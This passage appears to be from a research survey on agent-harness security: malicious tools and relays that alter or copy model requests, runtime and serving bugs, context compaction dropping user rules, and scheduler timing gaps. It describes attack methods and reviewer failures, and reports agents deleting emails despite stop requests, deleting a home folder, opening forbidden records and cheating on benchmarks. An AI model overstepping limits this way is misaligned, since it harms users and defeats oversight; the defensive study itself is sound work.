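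The model in this case accurately relays the report it received, which is the same one it would have received for safe code. Attacks that altered tool output this way succeeded 71.4% of the time on average across the seven harnesses, ranging from 33.3% in Claude Code to 100% in OpenClaw.

This is a model-triggered failure, since the hook needs a tool call before it can rewrite anything, and a more thorough model might have avoided it. The vulnerabilities were in the source files, so a model that read those files could have noticed that they contradicted the report. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses keep the original output and record every change to it, which would let the user or another program discover the substitution. Without such a record, checking the source files may not reveal the problem, because a hook can also rewrite the output of the tool the model uses to read them.

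## Tools and relays that change what is done or reported

A tool can give the model a false result without a hook, because the tool's own code writes the result. A relay can also replace the model's request before the runtime receives it. In both cases, the model's original request may have been proper.

### A tool that does more than it reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to Anna. The model calls a tool named "send email" with Anna's address and the text. The tool delivers the message, posts a copy to a stranger's server, and returns "sent". The model doesn't normally see the tool's code, and a tool that only delivered the message would also return "sent", so training can't teach the model to tell the two apart. Asking the user to approve the email wouldn't help either, because the prompt would accurately describe the model's request but not mention the copy.

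This is a model-triggered failure under the counterfactual test. If the tool copies every message, a leak is exactly as likely as the model sending the email, and any model that does the task sends it. Preventing the leak would require using a different tool, inspecting the code before the call, or adding a network rule that blocks the tool from reaching the stranger's server.

Tools can also access data that the model doesn't pass to them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool can't normally read the user's conversation with the agent, but it inherits the agent's access to the file system, where the agent's memory, its reference documents and the user's API keys are often stored. The tool can read a key stored there even if the model leaves it out of the arguments.

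Hu and colleagues listed 13 harmful behaviors that a tool could hide, such as sending its arguments to an outside server, planting false records in the agent's memory, and encrypting files. They built 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each behavior. They also collected 10,573 real tools from three public catalogs and hid malicious code in 5,727 of them. They ran 130 of these altered tools by hand, and all of them worked as described while also carrying out the hidden behavior. Because the researchers made the malicious tools themselves, the collection does not show how common such tools are.

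Coding models wrote the harmful code, and models with their safety training intact wrote it for all 13 behaviors. Better refusals might make this harder for some attackers. But the main experiments used downloadable models whose safety training someone had already weakened or removed, and an attacker could do the same.

Scanning the code helps with some behaviors. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, missed nearly every malicious tool. Adding five other scanners, and counting a tool as flagged if any scanner flagged it, caught about 92% of the altered tools but also flagged 753 of 1,147 harmless code repositories, or 66%. (These totals are calculated from the study's breakdowns.) A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a tool is malicious by only 1.4. If one tool in a hundred were malicious, more than 98% of flagged tools would be harmless.

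One scanner, Cisco's MCP Scanner, uses a language model to read the code and did much better on the behavior in the email example. It caught 86% of the altered tools that sent their arguments to an outside server and flagged only 7 of the harmless repositories. It caught none of the tools that planted false records in the agent's memory. The tools in the study had to work and to differ from one another, but unlike a real attacker's tools, they didn't have to evade scanners.

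### Honest tools that reach too many files

A tool can also exceed its purpose because its developer left out a check. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this flaw in MCP tool servers that run on the user's computer. The user may approve a request to add one file to a code project, but the process that carries it out can read any file the user can. The researchers count a tool as vulnerable if an attacker who influences its arguments can make it access files beyond what its description and setup justify.

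Huang and colleagues cataloged 21,097 servers from nine registries and sorted the 4,806 they could run and examine. Of these, 787 (16.4%) had some ability to handle files although their stated function was something else. They acknowledge that this is a weak signal, because many servers have good reason to save data.

Their stronger evidence comes from planting a fake credential outside the area that a tool should need and then making three calls:

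- A malicious call without a sandbox had to return the credential.
- An ordinary call inside a sandbox had to work.
- The malicious call inside the same sandbox had to fail.

The researchers confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. In 136 of them, the credential appeared word for word in the tool's reply. The other 14 were confirmed by different evidence, such as a file the tool had written. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because the researchers tested candidates that already looked suspicious. A language model also helped decide what each tool should need, and nobody has measured how accurate those decisions are.

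One case involved Anthropic's server for Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. Its "git add" tool marks files to include in the next saved version of a project. Before version 2026.1.14, the tool accepted paths to files outside the project, such as the user's private login keys. A later request to display the marked changes returned the contents of those files.

The model plays a part in this failure because the attacker doesn't control the server and has to get a path into the model's request, perhaps through planted text in a bug report. A path that leads out of the project folder is visible in the tool call's arguments, so a careful model could refuse to pass it on. The tests began at the tool call, so they don't show how often a model would refuse. Symbolic links, which redirect to another location, are harder for the model to detect. If a file in the project is one,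 the model may see an ordinary file name while the server opens something else. An earlier flaw in MCP's reference file server involved such links.

### Why the agent can't recognize an altered reply

A relay can do more damage than a single tool because everything the agent and the model exchange passes through it. Web encryption protects a connection between two endpoints, and when a user points an agent at a relay, the relay is one of them. It decrypts the request and opens a separate encrypted connection to the model provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prompts, tool outputs, credentials and replies therefore exist inside the relay as plain text.

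Even when the agent's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the provider are both secure, the agent can verify only that a reply came from the relay, not that the relay received the same reply from the provider. That would take something like a digital signature from the provider, and Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces such a check.

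In the notation for a single step, the model produces *y*, the relay delivers *y′*, and the computer ends up in state E(*s*, *y′*). If the relay discards the model's reply and substitutes its own command, *y′* doesn't depend on *y*, so the failure is model-independent. Stealing a password the user typed is also model-independent, because the relay can copy it before the model receives the request. If the relay acts only when the model calls a particular tool, the failure is model-triggered.

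The model might detect the substituted command afterwards, because agents normally send the conversation so far with each new request, and the command would appear there as though the model had asked for it. But the relay also carries this history and can delete the command before the model receives it.

### Malicious relays on the market

*Your Agent Is Mine* tested whether relays do this in practice. The study bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the study ran a coding agent in a sandbox through each relay and executed every tool call that came back.

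Nine relays, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. Seventeen relays used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

The test found nine malicious relays out of 428, about 2%, but the true share could be higher. Two of the nine hid their behavior, one by waiting for 50 requests and the other by acting only when the agent was running without approval prompts on projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. The test would have missed any relay whose conditions it didn't happen to meet. The paid sample is also small. One malicious relay in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 18%.

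An honest operator can pass on the same risk. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon arrived. It exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions, 401 of which were already running without approval prompts. The relay software itself may also be malicious. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two versions of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source relay, that were published in March 2026 and stole credentials and wallets.

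### What happened when altered replies reached coding agents

Fu and colleagues measured the next step, in which the altered reply leads to an action on the computer. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each into three real bug-fixing tasks, one call per run, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration. The crudest attack replaced the model's reply with the malicious call. Subtler attacks added the call to the reply, rewrote the explanation to match the call, or regenerated the whole reply to make the call blend in.

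Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked no malicious calls in any of the ten permission settings tested. Changing the model behind Claude Code made no difference, which follows almost directly from the design. The model doesn't check calls between the relay and the tool, so even a much better model would have had no chance to reject them.

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading, but in these tests it did so only through instructions to the model, which couldn't stop a malicious call the model hadn't written. Settings with an automatic reviewer failed because the review requests passed through the same relay. The study didn't test settings in which a person approves each action, so an attentive user might still have caught some of the commands.

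Task success fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model, so the results gave users little reason for suspicion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment used recorded replies for the rest of each run. A live model might have noticed the strange command in its history and told the user.

The researchers then gave Claude Code a reviewer with its own direct connection to a model provider. They compared four reviewer models against an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted web domains and software packages. The ranges below cover the four kinds of attack.

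| Check before the action | Malicious calls stopped | Harmless calls among those blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

Only the quality of the reviewer's model matters here, and only because the harness gives that model a connection the relay doesn't control. Even the best reviewer let through about half of the subtler attacks, partly because file edits, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, never triggered a review.

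### Sealing the relay

Xie and colleagues propose a relay whose operator can't read or change the messages. The code that handles messages runs in an enclave, a region of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect or modify. In a procedure called attestation, the hardware signs a statement containing a hash of that code. A small program on the user's computer compares this hash with the hash of a version whose source code the user or their coding agent has reviewed, and sends nothing if the two differ. The code in the enclave forwards messages unchanged and can send them only to addresses fixed in advance.

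The security claim has a precise form. Let *b* be the user's request and *r* the provider's reply, and let *b′* and *r′* be the versions that arrive at the other end. Xie and colleagues prove that

P(*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*) ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter for any attacker with realistic computing power. The proof assumes that the enclave runs its program faithfully, that both connections are secure, and that the program really does copy messages unchanged. This last assumption rests on tests and on a review of 851 lines of code. In a trial, Claude Code found all ten of the faults that the researchers had planted in the code, and Codex found eight.

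All four kinds of attack described in *Your Agent Is Mine* succeeded against an ordinary relay and failed against the sealed one. Sealing added about two milliseconds to a small request.

The guarantee covers messages only in transit. If the model itself requests something harmful, a sealed relay delivers the request intact. The hash identifies the running code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone has to review it. The operator can still refuse service and observe the size and timing of messages, which may be enough for an eavesdropper to reconstruct some of a streamed reply. Xie and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the processor from the guarantee.

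A dishonest operator has no reason to adopt the design, so it protects only users who refuse to use relays that lack it. Users can avoid relay operators by connecting directly to the provider, but they lose the convenience that led people to use relays.

### Correct answers from harmful runs

Many evaluations of agents check only the final answer or the finished file. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such evaluations can't reveal a hidden side effect. If a harmless run and a harmful one have the same request, input and output, an evaluator who sees only those three things must call each run harmful with the same probability *p*. The evaluator is then right about the harmful run with probability *p* and about the harmless one with probability 1 − *p*. If both kinds of run are equally common, the average accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *p*)/2 = 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

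A real incident prompted the study. OpenAI had released a program that removes personal information from documents, and someone published another with the same description and functions that also installed software for stealing data. In the experiments, an agent had to choose among three similar programs for an ordinary task, such as transcribing speech. All three produced the correct output, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file.

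Across 1,500 runs with 20 models, agents ran the harmful program in 167 and completed the task each time. The harmful program was listed first in 162 of those 167 runs, and agents often examined only that program before running it.

Unlike the "send email" tool, these programs had code that the model could read before running them. Seven models never ran the harmful program, while one ran it in a third of its trials, so a better model could have prevented many of these failures. Better instructions could also have helped. In one test, telling the agent to compare all three programs reduced harmful runs from 27 out of 60 to none.

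The seven careful models did worse when the harmful program was the only one available, running it in 55 of 175 trials, almost a third. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' earlier success came from having safe alternatives and not from rejecting the harmful program. That seems too strong, because the same models ran a harmless program in all 175 trials where it was the only choice, so they could evidently tell the two apart much of the time.

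The failures in HarnessAudit, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues (not the relay researchers), come more clearly from the model itself. The benchmark contains 210 tasks in areas such as finance and health care, with decoy records that the agent should not open. A hidden log records every tool call, record access and message between agents.

Completing the task and staying within bounds were quite different abilities. On scales from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 0.82 for completion, the highest of the ten configurations, but only 0.21 for keeping to permitted records. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw scored 0.56 for completion and 0.71 for keeping to permitted records. Agents usually picked a sensible tool but then used it on the wrong record or shared information they should have kept private.

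Seven of the configurations used the same harness, OpenClaw, with different models, which is close to the comparison the counterfactual test requires. Their scores for keeping to permitted records ranged from 0.17 to 0.71, whereas all four models in the relay experiments had a result of zero. The harness also mattered in HarnessAudit, since GPT-5.4 averaged 0.53 for staying within bounds in OpenClaw and 0.34 in Codex, where it took many more actions. Some violations may have been honest mistakes, because the agents never received the audit rules and had to infer the limits from their tasks and roles.

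An investigator can use a log of tool calls to catch an agent that opens the wrong record, because the record appears in the call. The log would not reveal the tool that copies Anna's email, since it would contain only one proper request and the reply "sent". To find the copy, the investigator has to record what the tool's process does, including its network connections, as Xu and colleagues did in their sandbox. For a relay, the investigator needs the provider's record of what the model wrote and the runtime's record of what arrived. If the harmful command appears only in the runtime's record, the model didn't write it.

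### Checking a result through a second channel

A careful model can reduce some of these risks by reading a tool's code, if it is available, and comparing the tool with alternatives before using it. This fails when the tool runs on someone else's server, and is less reliable when the harmful code is buried in other packages that the tool loads. One of the SINGED experiments placed the harmful code at different depths. Agents that compared all the programs ran the harmful one in 9 of 216 trials, while agents told only to deliberate ran it in 34 of 216.

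After a call, the model can check the result another way, for example by using a different tool to read the list of recipients in the mailbox's "sent" folder. This would expose a tool that added a stranger to the email, but only after the email was sent. The check would find nothing if the tool had posted the text directly to an outside server.

A second channel is useful only if it can fail independently of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two tools has a 2% chance of returning a false result, and that any two false results would agree. If the tools fail independently, both mislead the model in 0.04% of cases. If a single malicious relay carries both results and has a 2% chance of altering them, the risk stays at 2% despite the second tool.

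The relay is the hardest case for a careful model, because for any check the model makes, both the request and the answer pass through the relay. A reliable check has to be done by code on the user's computer or by a reviewer with its own connection to a provider.

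## Faults in the runtime that connects the model to the computer

A check that runs on the user's computer helps only if its code works. That code is part of the runtime, which has bugs like any other program. A bug there can cause harm even when the model is well trained, no plugin or tool is malicious, and no relay alters the messages.

### What each component has to get right

Zhang and colleagues divide the runtime into seven components, and a fault in any one of them can undo the work of the rest.

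The prompt builder has to include what the model needs for its next step and keep outside text separate from trusted instructions. From March 26 to April 10, 2026, a change to Claude Code caused it to leave out information the model needed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic found nothing wrong with the servers that ran the model.

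The parser has to pass on what the model wrote. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a lost refusal, the model might have quoted a dangerous command while explaining why it wouldn't run it, and the parser might have kept only the command. An action the model does request can also get lost. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) reports that SGLang, a program that runs models on a server, returns a tool call as plain text unless the operator switches on a parser for it, so the action never happens. A similar program, vLLM, rejects the request, which makes the missing setting obvious.

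The tool dispatcher has to run the tool the model named, in the environment the user expects. For about three months, Codex CLI started commands with environment variables (named settings that a program inherits from whatever starts it) that differed from those in the user's shell. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates the first affected release to October 1, 2025. Programs fell back to other behavior without showing an error, and OpenAI's investigation that month, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), did not find the cause. OpenAI fixed the fault after Fitch reported it in January 2026.

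A later failure in Codex also involved an environment variable, but the model made the error. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), explained in July 2026 why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. The model tried to point the variable HOME, which holds the location of the user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The dispatcher carried out the model's commands as given. A more careful model would have prevented the loss. The sandbox might have prevented it too, but most of the affected users were running Codex without it.

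The extension loader has to wait for the permission gate before it runs any of an extension's code. Otherwise, even a setup hook written in good faith may install software or change a setting when the user would have refused permission.

The memory writer has to record where a note came from. If it saves advice from a web page without the source, the prompt builder may present that advice in a later session as though the user had written it.

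The network client must not expose private data, including in logs and error messages. One OpenClaw security advisory concerns a Telegram address that the runtime wrote into an error message. Programs control Telegram bots through addresses that contain the bot's access token, so anyone who read the message could get the token.

The permission gate has to decide before an action takes effect, but Zhang and colleagues describe one that decides afterward. Suppose the runtime deletes a file and then checks whether the deletion is allowed. The gate correctly denies the deletion and the log records the denial, but the file is already gone. A test that examined only the gate's decisions would miss the fault.

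### Which faults a better model could prevent

Zhang and colleagues sort runtime faults into five categories, which they derived from STRIDE, a standard list of security threats. The last column of this table adds the usual result of the counterfactual test.

| Category | Example | Usual result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | A folder's name enters the trusted instructions unchecked | Model-decided |
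| Tool and skill execution | The runtime builds a shell command from unchecked text | Model-triggered; model-independent if code runs on loading |
| Permission and isolation | A tool reaches files outside its folder | Model-triggered |
| Network and communication | A credential ends up in a log | Model-triggered or model-independent, depending on what starts the request |
| Authentication and authorization | An entry point accepts commands from anyone | Model-independent |

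Prompt-handling faults still cause harm through the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit the runtime without putting anything in the model's prompt, and they cite three OpenClaw advisories. In one of the three, however, OpenClaw inserted the name of a project folder into the system prompt, which the model reads. A model that ignored instructions in folder names would prevent the harm. Their argument fits the Telegram address better, because the runtime writes the error message itself.

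Missing authentication can let an outsider send the runtime a command that it carries out without calling the model. This is the clearest case of a failure that training the model cannot prevent. Some entry points only pass a message to the model, though, and the model can still decline the request.

In the other three categories, whether a careful model can catch the fault depends largely on what it can see. It can catch a suspicious file path in its own tool call, as with Anthropic's Git server, but not a missing sandbox, which lets a proper request reach more of the computer than anyone intended.

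### Searching OpenClaw's source code

Zhang and colleagues wrote ClawAudit to find such faults. It is a set of rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for error patterns. They collected the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw's maintainers published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, and recovered usable code from before the fix for 446 of them. Of these 446, they used the 229 published before April 1 to write the rules, then tested the rules once on the 217 published later.

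On the later advisories, the new rules raised recall (the share of known faults that a tool finds) from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. Results on the earlier advisories were within four percentage points of these, so the rules were not simply overfitted to their examples. The gain was largest for faults with a recognizable code pattern. For example, Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 faults involving symbolic links, while the new rules found 13. Incomplete blocklists remained difficult to detect because they look just like complete ones, and CodeQL found only half of them even with the new rules.

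The recall figures probably overstate how many faults the rules find. A fault counted as found if a rule raised a warning anywhere in a file that the repair later changed, so an unrelated warning in that file counted too. Running the same rules on the repaired files would have shown how often this happened, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

Most of the warnings on live code were false. The two programs produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings about the June 5, 2026 version of OpenClaw. A reviewer checked 25 from each and found three correct in each set, or 12%. The share among all the warnings may be lower, because the sample was spread across the rules and so overrepresented those that rarely fire. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, and none came from the rules that fired most often. A warning counted as correct if the code matched the pattern, whether or not anyone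 could exploit it.

Each advisory records a fault that someone found and reported, whether or not it caused harm. A count of advisories omits unreported faults, and a popular project that many people examine will tend to have more advisories than an obscure one with the same bugs.

### Instructions lost when the context is shortened

A model can't follow an instruction that the runtime has removed from its context. This is usually a side effect of compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

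In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), this workflow had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which "it lost my original instruction". The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

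The lost instruction does not explain why the agent continued after she told it three times to stop. Either the runtime held her messages back while the agent was working, or the model received them and continued anyway. Her account does not show which.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b in 100 sessions. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among the 75 that had lost the rule. The agent therefore deleted emails in 37% of the sessions without the rule and in 8% of those with it. (The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, so they are not 100 independent trials.)

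When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This is a failure of the model, because the agent had the rule and broke it. The summary may have contributed by changing the task as well as dropping the rule. In one session, the summary changed a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule that the agent would later have a reason to break. No model broke the rule while it was in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. In a closer check of 81 compacted runs, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% figure describes aggressive compaction. Agents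 broke rules in 28% of runs when summaries were limited to 15 words, and in 7% when the limit was 300 words.

The increase in violations depended heavily on the kind of rule. Violations of an organization's own rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, rose from zero to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only six points. Training teaches models to refuse many requests that would violate general norms, even without instructions, but it can't supply a rule that only one company has. Once that rule is gone, the context may be identical to that of a company that allows outside email, and the best the model can do is follow a general habit, such as asking before it sends or deletes anything.

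The resulting deletions and emails are model-decided under the counterfactual test, because a more cautious model could have asked first. Training can also help earlier, when the summary is written, because a model usually writes it. Chen had three models work from one another's summaries, with 15 runs for each pairing. Agents broke rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. The agent also mattered. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33%, so Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summarizer and not the agent is too strong.

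*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports equally large differences on a task with three rules against cheating. The harness asked for summaries that kept the user's constraints, but on average each summary by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The losses accumulate because each summary builds on the one before. Across the models, about 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. The cheating in the study began before any compaction, so the missing rules did not cause it.

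They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the summaries dropped 19% of the users' 269 constraints. Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 83%, but they mostly tested smaller models and inserted the rules into long histories, many of them stitched together from unrelated conversations. The 19% figure is probably closer to everyday use. In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can recover the descriptions from the files it has already written, but the instructions often exist only in the conversation.

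The harness determines whether keeping a rule depends on a summary. Some harnesses discard the oldest messages, and then the rule disappears whichever model is installed. Chen tried this with AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and the agent broke the rule in all 20 runs. In another test, the harness stored the rules separately and inserted them word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens each time, and violations fell to zero in all seven models. The method requires someone to identify which rules to keep. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a separate program, which retained just over 90% of such rules.

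### Faults in the software that serves the model

Alignment training ends with a fixed set of parameters. Serving software, also called an inference engine, then calculates the probabilities P(*y* | *c*) from those parameters and chooses each token. A fault in that software changes the output without changing the model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer contexts. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A configuration error made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies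 and obvious syntax errors in code. A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

More training might not help with the compiler bug, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first token of a model's answer to a dangerous request can begin a refusal (probability 0.98), begin to comply (0.015) or begin something else (0.005). If the software drops the refusal token and rescales the other two, the probability of complying becomes 0.015 ÷ 0.02 = 0.75. Now suppose further training makes both alternatives ten times less likely, which raises the probability of refusal to 0.998. After the same fault, the probability of complying is still 0.0015 ÷ 0.002 = 0.75.

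Real models are less fragile than this. A refusal can begin in many ways, and a model that starts badly can correct itself a few words later. Anthropic reported worse answers but no dangerous ones, and it says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes.

Other serving faults depend more on the model. Small rounding errors change the choice of token only when two candidates are almost tied, so they are less likely to affect a model with a strong preference for refusing. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines running a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and found that the model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes some of the differences between engines to default settings, which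 an operator can correct, and the rest to numerical drift. In his own tests, replacing one component of one engine changed the text of 39% to 55% of replies. Most such changes may be harmless, but a safety evaluation on one engine is only approximate evidence about the same model on another.

Serving faults are common enough for researchers to catalog them. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 929 bugs from five engines. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved cases in vLLM and SGLang in which the server kept responding normally but the quality of its answers fell. One of these faults cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. Others produced broken tool calls, which the agent's parser then had to handle.

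Faults that affect few users are harder still to notice. OpenAI found that some Codex replies switched language mid-sentence because of a bug in the code that makes the output fit a required format. It estimated that the bug had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. After its own three faults, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, which tests the model and the serving software together.

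## Schedulers, retries and actions that start without the model

A parser or an inference engine can spoil a step the model takes. A scheduler can start an action without any step by the model, and retry code can repeat an action the model requested only once. Schedulers and retry code can cause harm even when they work as their developers intended.

### How timed work starts

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent framework, inspired by OpenClaw, whose scheduler has four modes. OpenClaw also has a heartbeat, which starts an agent run at regular intervals.

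| What the scheduler starts | Example | What the model can affect during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A reminder at 9 a.m. | Nothing |
| Script | Copying files every night | Nothing |
| Agent run | Drafting a weekly report | Every action it requests |
| Script, then agent run | Collecting sales figures, then interpreting them | Only what happens after the script |
| Heartbeat | Going through a checklist every 30 minutes | Every action it requests |

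Zhu and colleagues recommend scripts for tasks that need no judgment, because a script behaves the same way every time and uses no tokens. Scripts run outside the agent runtime, so its permission checks on tools don't apply to them. When a script runs before an agent does, it resembles a session-start hook, because its effects are complete before the harness calls the model.

The model may still have been involved in creating the job. SemaClaw gives agents a built-in tool for managing scheduled tasks, and it pre-approves built-in tools. If that tool can create script jobs, a model could schedule a command that it would otherwise need permission to run. Such a job, if harmful, would be model-decided, even though it runs without the model.

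*Agents of Chaos* explains that in a heartbeat, the gateway prompts the model to follow a checklist stored in a file. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed reply, which OpenClaw hides from the user. Otherwise it may answer an email, run a script or contact the user. The agent can edit the checklist, so a bad instruction that gets into the file can take effect half an hour later with no user present, although the model can still decline it.

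The model can't start a run itself. During a two-week laboratory trial with six OpenClaw agents, scheduled jobs and heartbeats frequently failed to fire. People often had to restart jobs or trigger them by hand until an upgrade on February 10, 2026, fixed part of the problem.

### A scheduled run without its memory tools

A run that does start may lack tools that the same agent has in conversation. Liu (2026), in *Channel Fracture*, documents a case in a working installation of the Hermes harness with five agent profiles. The administrator's agent had to store the format of a daily report in another agent's long-term memory. Liu tried three ways of doing this:

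- Writing directly to the other agent's database worked.
- Asking the other agent to save the format itself worked, once its memory was configured and its gateway restarted.
- Scheduling a job under the other agent's profile failed, because neither of the two memory tools was available to the run.

Hermes's scheduler always switches memory off for scheduled jobs, so that their prompts do not enter the agent's memory of its user. The harness therefore does not offer the model the memory tools. Training cannot enable a model to use a tool that the harness has not loaded, so this failure would occur with any model.

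Liu calls the failure silent because the job finished without an error and passed a twelve-point checklist. But the model had reported in the job's output that the memory tools were unavailable, and the checks did not take this into account. The evidence comes from one task on one installation. The paper's 210 controlled trials concern other faults, such as several programs writing to the same file at once.

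### A job that outlives its permission

The missing memory tools prevented a legitimate action. A scheduler can also carry out an action that has stopped being legitimate. Suppose a company shares its customer list with a contractor every Friday:

1. On Monday the owner approves the arrangement, and the scheduler stores a script together with an access token for the customer database.
2. On Wednesday the contract ends, and the owner tells the agent to stop sharing the list.
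3. On Friday the scheduler starts the script. The token still works, so the contractor receives the list.

The owner changed the permission in the conversation, but the job relied on a separate record of it, the token. No model takes part in step 3, although a careful model might have offered to delete the job on Wednesday.

If the scheduled job is an agent run, the model can refuse on Friday if it knows that the instruction was withdrawn on Wednesday. But OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs in a session separate from the main conversation. The context may then contain Monday's instruction but not its withdrawal, just as it would if the contract were still in force.

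Two systems partly address this problem. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes Hive, a system of coding agents in which each agent rereads its policy file at every run, so a changed rule applies from the next run without a restart. But the rule is text for the model to read and would not stop a script. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks scheduler input more strictly than what the operator types. Those checks look for unsafe requests, though, and a routine email to a contractor may look just as safe after the contract ends as it did before. The case for this failure rests on design analysis like this, not on measured harm.

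### An approval for a situation that has changed

A permission can still be valid after the facts it was based on have changed. Suppose an agent finds that a dataset has passed validation and asks the user for permission to publish it. The user approves 40 minutes later. By then a second validation has failed, but the harness publishes the data as approved. SemaClaw's approval system stores the pending tool call and is designed to resume it after a delay of any length. The model is idle during the delay, so it cannot notice the change.

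Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". If harmful changes occur at random at an average rate *r*, the probability of at least one during a gap of length *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At a hypothetical rate of one per hour, the risk is about 0.05% for a gap of 1.7 seconds between two tool calls and 49% for a 40-minute wait for approval. These odds don't apply to an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

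The 1.7-second figure comes from *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), which examined 66 tasks such as banking and managing a calendar. Lilienthal and Hong judged that 56 of the tasks could involve such a gap. Merging a check and the action that follows it into a single tool call cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With two further defenses, the share of runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of two or three tasks. These figures measure opportunities for harm rather than actual harm. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a study closer to real use that found the gap exploitable in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

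Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when data changes after a harness checks it but before the harness writes. A script proposed changes to a database, and a second program altered the data in that gap. When the harness checked the data and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check at all. That share equals five of the test's eleven conditions, which suggests that the early check stopped none of the harmful changes. When the database checked the data as part of the write itself, none of the 3,520 decisions ended in an unsafe write.

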